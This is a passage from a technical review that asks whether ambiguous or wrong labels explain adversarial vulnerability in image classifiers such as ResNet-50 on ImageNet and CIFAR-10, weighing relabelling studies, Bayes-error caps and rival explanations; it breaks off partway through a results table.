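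Counting these answers as correct lowers the error under attack from 92.04% to 76.78%. These figures are consistent only if the correction was applied only to the pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The attack fooled the network on about 90% of those pictures according to the recorded labels, and on about 70% according to the workers. The 76.78% still includes all the other pictures as errors, although workers had accepted more than half of the network's original answers to them.

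The 70% is best read as a minimum, because the attack wasn't designed to avoid valid labels, and one that was might have produced a higher figure. On the other hand, a yes-or-no question about a single proposed class encourages people to agree, as it did when ImageNet's organisers used it. The workers' answers also depended on how much of the picture they saw. Agreement rose from 22.01% to 30.80% when Stock and Cisse showed only the regions that had most influenced the network. The test covers only one network, which was not trained to resist attacks, and a fiftieth of ImageNet's classes.

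Nobody appears to have published robust accuracy on corrected ImageNet labels, whether ReaL or ReImageNet. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports accuracy on the ReaL labels and accuracy under an FGSM attack of 8/255, but as separate tests of the same networks. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports results on ReaL and on ImageNet-A, a set of hard but unaltered photographs. Measuring robust accuracy on corrected labels would take little work, since ReImageNet already supplies the valid labels and the attack needs only the modified objective above.

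### Where attacked pictures end up

Without corrected labels, the classes that networks assign to attacked pictures provide some indirect evidence. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took the 19,025 validation pictures that seven networks all classified correctly. They computed each attack on one network, using PGD or a second method that keeps the L2 change small, and recorded which class the other networks gave. They collected 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred, meaning that they also fooled a network they were not made for.

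For 71% of the attacked pictures, the new answer was one of the four classes that the second network had ranked just below the correct one for the unaltered picture. A wrong class picked at random would be one of those four only 0.4% of the time.

Many of the new classes were also close relatives of the old ones. Of the adversarial examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% ended up in another canine class, compared with about 13% for a random choice, since ImageNet has 130 canine classes. Smaller groups show the same pattern:

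| Group | Classes | Stayed within the group | Expected from a random wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these "plausible misclassifications" and doubt that they should count as successful attacks. They point out that the answer depends on how the classifier is used, since confusing two road signs can cause harm that confusing two brown dogs does not.

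But a plausible label can still be wrong. A classifier that calls a whippet a greyhound is wrong unless the picture shows too little to tell the breeds apart. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that attacked pictures stay within their group more often for living things than for artefacts, while much of ImageNet's ambiguity comes from household objects that appear together. In ReImageNet, a third of pictures have another valid label. Even if the same share of adversarial examples came from such pictures, and every one of those landed on another valid label, more than half of the 71% would still be wrong.

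A simpler explanation for the 71% is that an attack changes the answer as soon as another logit overtakes the top one, and the next-highest logits have the smallest gap to close. This holds for clear pictures as well as ambiguous ones. The experiment is also hard to generalise from. Its attacks had a budget of 38/255, nearly ten times the usual one for ImageNet, because smaller changes seldom transfer between networks. An attacker with direct access to a network can also move a picture further from its original class than one who relies on transfer.

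*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that a targeted attack can often find a picture close to the original that the network puts in a given wrong class. The paper distinguishes three ways of choosing the target class: at random, the easiest to reach, or the hardest. For ImageNet, it approximates the last two by trying 100 random classes. The easiest target may well be a second valid label. But if a picture has two valid labels, the chance that a randomly chosen class other than the recorded one is valid is 1 in 999, and even with six valid labels it is only 0.5%. Label ambiguity therefore explains almost none of the successes of attacks with random targets.

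Stock and Cisse left out attacks with random targets partly because these attacks often need larger changes, especially when the target is far from the classes that an untargeted attack reaches. A low success rate for random targets would not prove that a network is safe, since the attacker might still reach some other invalid class.

### Uncertain labels and errors on CIFAR-10

ImageNet has no large set of human label distributions, but CIFAR-10 does: the one that Peterson and colleagues collected for its 10,000 test pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used it to ask whether classifiers make their errors on pictures that people find uncertain. For a picture x with recorded label c, they define

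label uncertainty = 1 − p(c|x) + max over y ≠ c of p(y|x)

The score is 0 if everyone gives the recorded label and 2 if everyone gives the same other label. If 60% of people give the recorded label and 40% give one other label, the score is 0.8. At a score of 1 or more, some other class is at least as probable as the recorded one. More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

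The pictures that the leading adversarially trained networks of the time misclassified were more uncertain than average, with mean scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all test pictures. The more accurate a network was, the more uncertain the pictures it still misclassified tended to be. But an average of 0.23 means that at most 23% of the errors can have a score of 1 or more, and people's first choice matched the recorded label on the rest.

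Zhang and Evans then estimated how much robustness is possible. An attack can succeed on any picture within the budget of a misclassified point, so a classifier that gets at least 8% of unaltered pictures wrong is most robust when its errors fall where the fewest other pictures are within reach. An earlier method searched for such a region without considering labels and put the highest possible robust accuracy at about 90% for an L∞ budget of 8/255. Zhang and Evans allowed only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, similar to that of real networks' errors, and the limit fell to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

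By these figures, taking account of labels explains 8 of the 34 points between the best network and perfect robustness, and 16 remain unexplained. The 82% is an estimate from a search that places boxes one at a time on half of the test pictures. It applies to classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, so a more accurate classifier could exceed it.

Their last experiment measures the effect of ambiguous test pictures most directly. They let one adversarially trained network abstain on the 2% of pictures with the most uncertain labels. Its robust accuracy was 60.4% on the remaining pictures, compared with 59.5% on the full set. These figures imply that the network withstood attack on only about 15% of the uncertain pictures. Those pictures were far easier to attack than the rest, but they accounted for only about 4% of successful attacks because there were so few of them. ImageNet has a much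 larger share of ambiguous pictures, so the effect there could be larger.

### Caps from the Bayes error

Uncertain labels also limit what any classifier can score, however well it resists attack. The error of the Bayes-optimal classifier on unaltered pictures, called the Bayes error, is

Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(c|x) ]

An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed one minus the Bayes error. If a third of all pictures had labels split 60–40 and the rest were unambiguous, the Bayes error would be 13.3% and robust accuracy could not exceed 86.7%. ImageNet's limit must be higher, because EVA-02 already matches 91.33% of the recorded labels. If any valid label counts as correct, label ambiguity no longer limits robust accuracy in this way.

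Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive much lower caps on certified robust accuracy, the share of pictures for which a program has proved that no adversarial example exists within the budget. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, they calculate a cap of 67.49%. The best certified result they cite, from 2023, was 62.84%.

One of their theorems assumes that a classifier is robust on a picture only if its answer matches every label with nonzero probability. A picture split 60–40 between two labels then counts as a complete loss, whereas the ordinary Bayes error counts it as a 40% loss. Even one annotator's mistaken click is enough to make a picture a complete loss. In the example above, the cap would drop from 86.7% to 66.7%. Zhang and Sun note that annotators gave more than one label to over a third of CIFAR-10's test pictures.

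The 67.49% comes from a different formula, which works in three steps.

1. Give every point within the budget of a picture a share of that picture's label, so that each point ends up with an average of its neighbours' labels. This averaging can only raise the Bayes error. On one artificial dataset it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.
2. Count as lost every point that lies within the budget of a boundary between the averaged classes.
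3. For the remaining points, count the probability of all labels except the most likely one.

The formula needs the probability of every possible picture in each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump on each known picture and adding up the bumps. This assumption is demanding for pictures with 3,072 pixel values, and it determines most of the result. They put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, between 3.1% and 5.2%, yet the cap for CIFAR-10 is more than 32 points below 100%. Most of that gap comes from how close together the estimated classes lie, and only a small part comes from uncertainty about the labels of real pictures.

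The cap is probably wrong. Zhang and Sun derive it for every possible classifier, but in the same year Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the perturbation budget used for the cap. Both figures can be correct only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images.

The formula can also give a nonzero error when the true error is zero, because it applies the budget twice. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, one class ends at 0, the other begins at 2.5, and the budget is 1. A boundary at 1.25 resists every attack. But the averaging in step 1 extends the classes to 1 and 1.5, and step 2 then counts the averaged points within 1 of the other class as errors.

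Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, also considered a weaker standard that tolerates errors on up to a tenth of the points around a picture. Under this standard, their cap for CIFAR-10 rises to about 91%. The standard suits random disturbances better than attacks, because an attacker needs to find only one point that the classifier gets wrong.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

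So far the second valid label was in the picture before the attack. An attack can also create ambiguity, by altering a picture until the recorded label no longer fits. Corrected labels such as ReaL cannot detect this, because they describe the original. A scoring rule that covers both cases has to use the labels that are valid for the altered picture x′, so that an attack succeeds only if

f(x′) is not in V(x′)

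and somebody has to look at x′ to find out what V(x′) is.

Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their network. The three marked each answer as low or high confidence and afterwards classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions. The people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. The researchers then assumed that people would have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network had classified correctly under attack, which gives an average human score of 90.46% on the full test set. This is close to the ceiling that their scaling laws predict for networks.

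The 90.46% is a rough estimate because it relies on three judges from the team that built the network. Nobody checked the 7,371 pictures. The figure also does not measure how well people resist attack, since the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people.

To separate unrecognisable pictures from ordinary human mistakes, the team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four participants named the recorded class, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one altered horse looks like a dog. The remaining invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object.

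The attack created most of this confusion. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Their accuracy on the originals was about 85% if the 25% is a relative drop, or about 89% if it is a difference in percentage points. Some of the pictures were therefore hard to begin with, as one would expect at 32 by 32 pixels.

Such changes may be rarer in attacks on ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which small changes to ImageNet pictures fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks. An attack that fools such a network apparently has to alter features that people use too, so the share of invalid pictures could grow as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues do not determine how common such pictures are in ImageNet tests.

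Adversarial training can also add ambiguous examples to a dataset whose original labels were clear. The team shows an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten PGD steps used in training, but is still labeled "horse".

Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid pictures account for 28% of the successful attacks. In the other 1,902, the recorded class was still recognisable, but the network got it wrong.

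## Why clearly labelled images are vulnerable too

Attackers can fool an ordinary network on nearly any photograph, including one that shows a single object with a single name. This is the strongest objection to the idea that ambiguous labels are the main cause of adversarial examples. Conflicting labels on some training images could still affect how a network handles all the others, but several rival explanations don't involve ambiguity.

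### The other two thirds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Because its robust accuracy is zero over the whole set, it is zero on clear images as well as ambiguous ones.

In ReImageNet, a third of the validation images are ambiguous. If the ResNet-50 classified all of them correctly before the attack, they would account for 33.3 of the 76.5 points it loses. The other 43.2 points must come from images with at most one valid label. If the network is equally accurate on both kinds of image, the clear ones account for 51 points. Making every ambiguous image immune to attack would raise robust accuracy to at most 33.3%.

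Ambiguity explains even less of the vulnerability on benchmarks whose classes rarely overlap. The accuracy of Salvatore and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network falls from 94.78% to 0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, even though people almost always agree on the label for most CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks trained on MNIST are vulnerable too, although only a few of its handwritten digits are ambiguous, such as a 1 that looks like a 7. Sanyal and colleagues found some wrong labels in both datasets, but concluded that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

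Ambiguity may still have some effect. At the usual perturbation budgets, attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so clear and ambiguous images appear equally vulnerable even if much smaller perturbations are enough to fool the network on the ambiguous ones.

### Curves with computed labels

Kindermans and Staats (2022) come closest to a direct test in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They trained a ResNet-34 to classify 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. A program turned random numbers into 100 points along each curve and checked whether the lines joining the points crossed, so no person had to choose a label. The training set contained 66 million drawings, over 50 times as many images as ImageNet's. They used each drawing only once, so the network had little opportunity to memorise individual labels.

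The classifier labelled 98.75% of new drawings correctly. A PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, whose changes are very hard to spot, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

Kindermans and Staats also measured how clear each drawing was by finding how far its underlying numbers had to change before the curve gained or lost a crossing. Of the network's ordinary mistakes, 53% were on drawings within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 6% of all drawings. Under attack, however, the network failed about as readily on curves with large, obvious loops as on borderline ones.

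A few drawings may still be ambiguous in practice, because two curves that almost touch can produce nearly the same pixels but have different labels. The 6% figure suggests these cases are too rare to explain a drop of 86 points.

In another test, the attacker could alter only the underlying numbers, so every altered image was a genuine curve. The program recomputed the label each time, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Training with random pixel noise raised accuracy under the original pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. Kindermans and Staats conclude that most of the successful attacks had produced images unlike any in the training data, and that even perfect labels give the network no information about how to classify such images.

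They accept the argument that ImageNet images with multiple valid labels can lead to a worse classifier, but they expect that a similar dataset with more and cleaner data would still produce adversarial examples. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it used line drawings in two classes, which are much simpler than ImageNet's photographs. It shows that networks can be vulnerable without ambiguous labels, but it doesn't measure how much ambiguity adds to vulnerability on ImageNet.

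### Networks with no training at all

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a network can be easy to fool before it has seen a single label. They consider convolutional networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of the output H(x) decides the class. The core of the proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

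1. The output is close to zero: |H(x)| ≤ a for some constant a.
2. The gradient of H at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

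The required distance does not grow with the number of pixel values d, but the L2 size of a typical image grows like √d. The required change therefore shrinks like 1/√d relative to the image. For 150,528 values, 1/√d is 0.26%, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. A full version of the proof shows that a single gradient step is enough with a probability of at least 95%.

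The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose layers narrow from one to the next, with smooth activation functions. These networks are also untrained, so the attack only changes one arbitrary answer into another. Training could in principle remove this sensitivity or replace it with a different one. Still, the result shows that high-dimensional inputs and a common network design can produce such sensitivity without any labels.

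### Could ambiguous pictures spoil the rule for clear ones?

A defender of the argument from ambiguous labels can reply that conflicting labels on images of cluttered desks may also worsen a network's answers on images of bare desks, as in the earlier example of the T-shaped region. If so, counting ambiguous test images would understate the harm, because conflicting labels on a third of the training images could worsen its answers on all test images.

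The curve experiment shows that networks can fail without this kind of spillover, but it does not rule out spillover on ImageNet. To test for it, researchers could remove the ambiguous images from ImageNet's training set, perhaps with the help of Chen and colleagues' machine-generated labels, and train a network on the rest. They would train a second network on a set of the same size, made by removing images from each class at random. They would then attack both networks on images with one valid label and compare the smallest changes that fool each one. Robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget would probably be zero for both networks, so it would not show a difference between them.

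If ambiguous images worsen the rule a network learns for clear ones, the first network should withstand larger changes. But removing cluttered pictures also changes the kinds of scene in the training data, so isolating the effect of conflicting labels would still require the earlier comparison of random and consistent valid labels.

### Patterns that people can't see

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes written as y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

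average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst change allowed:

average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered pictures but not under attack. Suppose a faint texture scores +1 on dogs and −1 on cats, and an attacker can shift the score by 3. The average of y · f is 1 on unaltered pictures and −2 under attack, so the attacked texture indicates the wrong animal.

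To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled.

1. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and picked a new class for it, for example "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly, so that a standard network classified it as a cat.
3. They recorded the altered image, which still looks like a dog, as "cat".
4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

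The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has little label ambiguity because it merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

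Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relied on visible shapes would call the dogs in the test set cats. The new network could do well only by using the patterns that the attack had added, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that sceptical research groups replicated and extended these results. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question what the results mean. They built CIFAR-10 images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them by four methods, three of which use no labels. They then put a simple classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached when the network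 was trained on the original images. The worst of the four methods kept 79% of that accuracy with robust features and 31% with non-robust features.

Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. This view gives labels a larger role than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. However, removing these shortcuts did not make networks safe, since those that Li and colleagues trained without labels on the "robust" images were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack.

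If non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, relabelling should help little. A faint texture that predicts "desk" still predicts it after annotators add "mouse" to the list of valid labels. Correct labels might even make the texture a better predictor. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which non-robust features are dense and robust ones sparse, and proves that standard training in this model learns mainly the non-robust ones.

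Ambiguity could still make a network rely more on such features. When a picture shows both a desk and a mouse, the network cannot tell from the visible objects which of the two names the dataset recorded. It can lower its training loss by using any faint pattern that predicts the recorded label. A complete list of valid labels would remove that incentive, but only for choices among valid labels.

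### Boundaries that are too simple

Networks also tend to separate classes with simple boundaries, which can run closer to the data than necessary. Sanyal and colleagues give an example without label noise. The data lie in small discs in a plane, centred on the points (a, a) and (a, a + 1) for whole numbers a. A disc's class depends on whether the coordinates of its centre add up to an even or an odd number, so the discs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and those at (0, 1) and (1, 2) to the other.

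The straight line y = x + ½ separates the two classes perfectly. A more complicated rule divides the plane like a chessboard, with a unit square around the centre of each disc. An attacker has to move a point at the centre of a disc by 0.35 to cross the line, but by 0.5 to leave the square. The simpler rule is therefore easier to attack, even though both rules classify every unaltered point correctly.

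Sanyal and colleagues prove that, when attacks can exceed a certain size, every straight-line boundary that fits the training data leaves at least 0.05% of inputs open to attack, however many training examples there are. A chessboard rule resists attacks of that size and slightly larger ones. Because the guaranteed share is so small, the theorem shows only that correct labels do not prevent vulnerability, and it cannot explain why attacks on ordinary networks almost always succeed. The team also trained three small networks on clusters of coloured points. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and much closer to the data than those of a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point.

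If this explanation is right, finer labels should reduce adversarial vulnerability, because a network that must separate more classes needs a more detailed boundary. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which sorts its 100 classes into broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 classes and added up its logits within each group, and they trained another directly on the groups. The first had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tried.

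*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a related result for a small network trained on classes that each consist of several separate clusters. Gradient descent makes the network's units respond to an average of the clusters, which makes the network easy to attack. Giving each cluster its own label during training can produce the best possible robustness.

Cleaning ImageNet's labels, for example by merging "laptop" with "notebook", removes a conflict but leaves the network with fewer classes to separate, so on this account it should not make the network more robust. Finer labels also have limits, since ImageNet already distinguishes 120 breeds of dog and ordinary networks trained on it still have a robust accuracy of zero.

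### Images that only a network recognises

Salvatore and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. They call the set of such images the network's perceptual manifold for class c. For images with D pixel values, it is

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives, which may differ from the true label distribution. To collect samples from this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% sure of the class. They then measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

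(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along direction j. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and D if it is equal in every direction.

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8, it is over 130,000 out of 150,528. Natural photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, is about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the network's samples. Almost all the network's samples look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the images a network labels "cat" extend in nearly every direction, then any picture of a dog is close to an image the network labels "cat".

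They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its manifolds had and the further they lay from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds had a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimension) of about 250, far above that of natural photographs. Samples from a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes began to look like horses, dogs or deer. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same correlation.

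Adversarial training could change both dimension and vulnerability, so a correlation between them across networks does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. The measurement may also be partly circular. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the changed samples keep nearly all the variance of the original noise, and their participation ratio is close to its maximum. A high ratio may then be another sign that the network is easy to fool rather than the reason it is.

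A manifold's dimension is also a poor measure of its size, since even a tiny ball can have 3,072 dimensions. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, which treats each manifold as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random CIFAR-10-sized image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3, so the model gets the direction of the effect right but doesn't account for its full strength.

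Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, varied the number of pixels while keeping the pictures and labels the same. One of their datasets has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. As the size increased, the typical change per pixel value needed to fool a classifier built on the image–text model CLIP on 90% of the pictures fell from about a third of a brightness step to a tenth. If ambiguity were the cause, any trend should run the other way, because seeds are harder to tell apart in small pictures. But the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total L2 change needed roughly doubled, and larger images are easier to attack only if the limit on the change is set per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether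 the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

CLIP is a useful comparison because it learned from captions instead of class labels. Salvatore and colleagues defined CLIP's manifold for a text as all images whose similarity to that text is at least 0.6, about twice the score of an ordinary photograph with a matching description. For texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000, nearly the same as for the ResNet-50. A string of random letters gave the same result, although it doesn't describe any image.

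CLIP's training also contains conflicts, because a caption can leave out objects and the training method treats other pictures' captions as mismatches even when they fit. The comparison therefore shows that the pattern does not depend on ImageNet's single-label format, but the curves with computed labels are better evidence that it does not depend on ambiguity.

If high-dimensional manifolds are the cause, better labels for photographs will help only if they also shrink the set of noise-like images that the network accepts. Corrected labels don't do that directly, because the dataset contains no such images. Researchers could test for an indirect effect by measuring the participation ratio before and after relabelling.

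### Causes that can act together

Most of these explanations are compatible with one another and with some role for ambiguity. Ilyas and colleagues say that non-robust features need not be the only cause, and mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without them. Sanyal and colleagues treat wrong labels and simple boundaries as separate causes that can reinforce each other.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, likewise present their explanation as an addition to the others. A network often has to represent more classes than it has internal dimensions. A ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers. The directions that represent different classes then overlap, so evidence for one class also shifts the scores of others. They tested this on an artificial task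 in which each input contains separate evidence for every class and the correct class is the one with the most. They recomputed the correct class after each attack and counted the attack as successful only if that class had stayed the same. Small networks were still vulnerable, and the changes PGD found pointed in almost exactly the direction the overlaps predicted (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). Correcting labels would leave this overlap in place unless it also changed how many classes the network has to represent or how it arranges them.

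The evidence contradicts the claim that networks would resist attack if their labels did not conflict. It does not rule out the weaker claim that ambiguity brings some decision boundaries closer to the data and makes networks more likely to rely on fragile patterns. If this weaker claim is true, relabelling will mostly reduce adversarial switches between classes that share images.

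## Whether cleaner or richer labels make classifiers more robust

If conflicting labels make classifiers easy to fool, better labels should help, but experiments so far give this idea only weak support. Networks trained on richer labels resist a one-step attack somewhat more often, but in the only case where researchers also tried a stronger attack, the advantage shrank to one percentage point. Changing the labels seems to matter more during adversarial training, partly because the attack can make an image's label less accurate.

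"Better labels" can mean four things. The table applies each to a picture of a desk with a computer mouse on it.

| Change | Effect on the training target |
|---|---|
| Removing wrong labels | If the recorded label is "printer", the trainer drops the picture or corrects the label to "desk" |
| Listing all valid labels | The target becomes "yes" for both "desk" and "mouse" |
| Giving probabilities | The target becomes, for example, 0.6 for "desk" and 0.4 for "mouse" |
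| Using finer classes | "Desk" splits into classes such as "school desk" and "office desk" |

Removing wrong labels doesn't resolve the conflict between two similar pictures labelled "desk" and "mouse", because both labels are valid. Listing all valid labels does. Giving probabilities splits each picture's target between the labels, so that similar pictures no longer train the network towards different answers. Finer classes usually add ambiguity, since a photograph often doesn't show whether a desk belongs in a school or an office. If ambiguity were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, finer classes should make networks easier to fool.

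### Removing wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues state that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Their evidence is the theorem about straight-line boundaries and the small networks they trained on artificial points without any wrong labels. These results show that a network trained on perfect labels can still be vulnerable. They did not clean a real dataset and retrain a network on it, so their results don't show how much robustness cleaning would add.

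Paleka and Sanyal's comparison of human and official CIFAR-10 labels comes closer to a cleaning experiment if the human labels are treated as the starting point. Replacing them with the official labels corrects the 9% that differ, and the network became only slightly more robust.

On ImageNet, *Re-labeling ImageNet* tested the filter that Beyer and colleagues had used to remove training images whose labels contradict a model's prediction. With the filter, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.1% on the original validation labels but fell from 85.3% to 85.2% on the labels from Shankar's team, which allow several answers per image. The paper reports adversarial attacks on other networks but not on this ResNet-50.

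### Relabelled ImageNet training sets

*Re-labeling ImageNet* addresses both missing labels and the wrong labels that random cropping creates during training. Training usually uses a random crop of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, but keeps the label of the whole photograph. A crop of a desk that contains only the mouse may therefore be labelled "desk". The paper estimates that 8% of random crops don't overlap the labelled object. These crops have wrong labels even when the full photograph has only one valid label.

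The paper's method, ReLabel, gives each crop its own label in three steps:

1. A strong classifier, EfficientNet-L2, scores the classes separately for each cell of a 15-by-15 grid over the training image.
2. When the training program cuts out a crop, it averages the scores from that part of the grid.
3. A softmax turns the averages into a soft label for the crop.

With these labels, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9% on the original validation labels and from 83.6% to 85.0% on ReaL. Accuracy on the original validation labels was 78.4% when only the top class for each crop was kept, and 78.5% with one soft label for the whole image. With a single machine-chosen label for the whole image, it was 77.5%, the same as with ImageNet's own labels.

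The only adversarial attack in the paper is FGSM, with an unstated perturbation budget.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels | 25.7% |
| ReLabel | 31.3% |
| ReLabel and CutMix | 42.4% |
| ReLabel, CutMix and extra images | 45.0% |

ReLabel's 5.6-point gain is hard to interpret because FGSM is a weak attack. The standard ResNet-50 that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of zero, so most or all of the 25.7% would probably disappear under a stronger attack, and the 31.3% might too.

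Even if the gain is real, the extra valid labels may not be the cause. ReLabel also corrects the labels of crops, softens the targets and passes on what EfficientNet-L2 learned from 300 million other images. The paper tested the parts of the method separately for ordinary accuracy but not under attack, and it gives no FGSM result for label smoothing, a simpler way to soften labels. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion, added a further 11.1 points, about twice as much as ReLabel. Since CutMix creates pictures with two valid labels, the result suggests that such pictures do no harm when the target includes both labels.

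In 2026, Chen and colleagues relabelled the training set with an average of 1.23 labels per image. They trained networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, using targets that combine the original label with soft labels for the objects in the image. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 78.7% on the original validation labels and from 84.1% to 85.6% on ReaL. The accuracy of ViT-Base, a larger network, fell from 83.7% to 83.4% on the original labels but rose from 88.2% to 88.8% on ReaL.

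Their program often misses synonyms and parts, so they went through pairs of classes that often occur together and identified those that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "airliner" and "wing". Adding the missing partner label raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ReaL by another 0.3 points. This experiment deals with ambiguity more directly than ReLabel does, but they measured only ordinary accuracy. The supplementary tests cover other network designs, image sizes and datasets, but no adversarial attacks.

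### People's answers as training targets

The clearest comparison of labels comes from CIFAR-10H, in which Peterson and colleagues collected human label distributions for the CIFAR-10 test pictures. On Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 pictures into the ten classes. After excluding 14 people who failed too many checks on obvious pictures, the researchers had 511,400 judgments of 10,000 pictures, or about 51 per picture. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are small enough for people to disagree about, but about 30% of the pictures account for most of the disagreement.

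Peterson and colleagues first trained networks of eight designs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They then trained two versions of each design further on 9,000 of the test pictures, one with the official hard labels and the other with the share of people who chose each class. They tested both versions on the remaining 1,000 pictures, and did this ten times so that each test picture was held out once. Both versions saw the same pictures, so the main difference was the labels.

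The table gives the results after an FGSM attack with a budget of 4, presumably on a 0–255 brightness scale. The loss is the average cross-entropy for the official label. The designs that gained the most accuracy from human labels come first.

| Network | Hard labels: accuracy | Hard labels: loss | Human labels: accuracy | Human labels: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (preact) | 17% | 6.3 | 29% | 2.6 |
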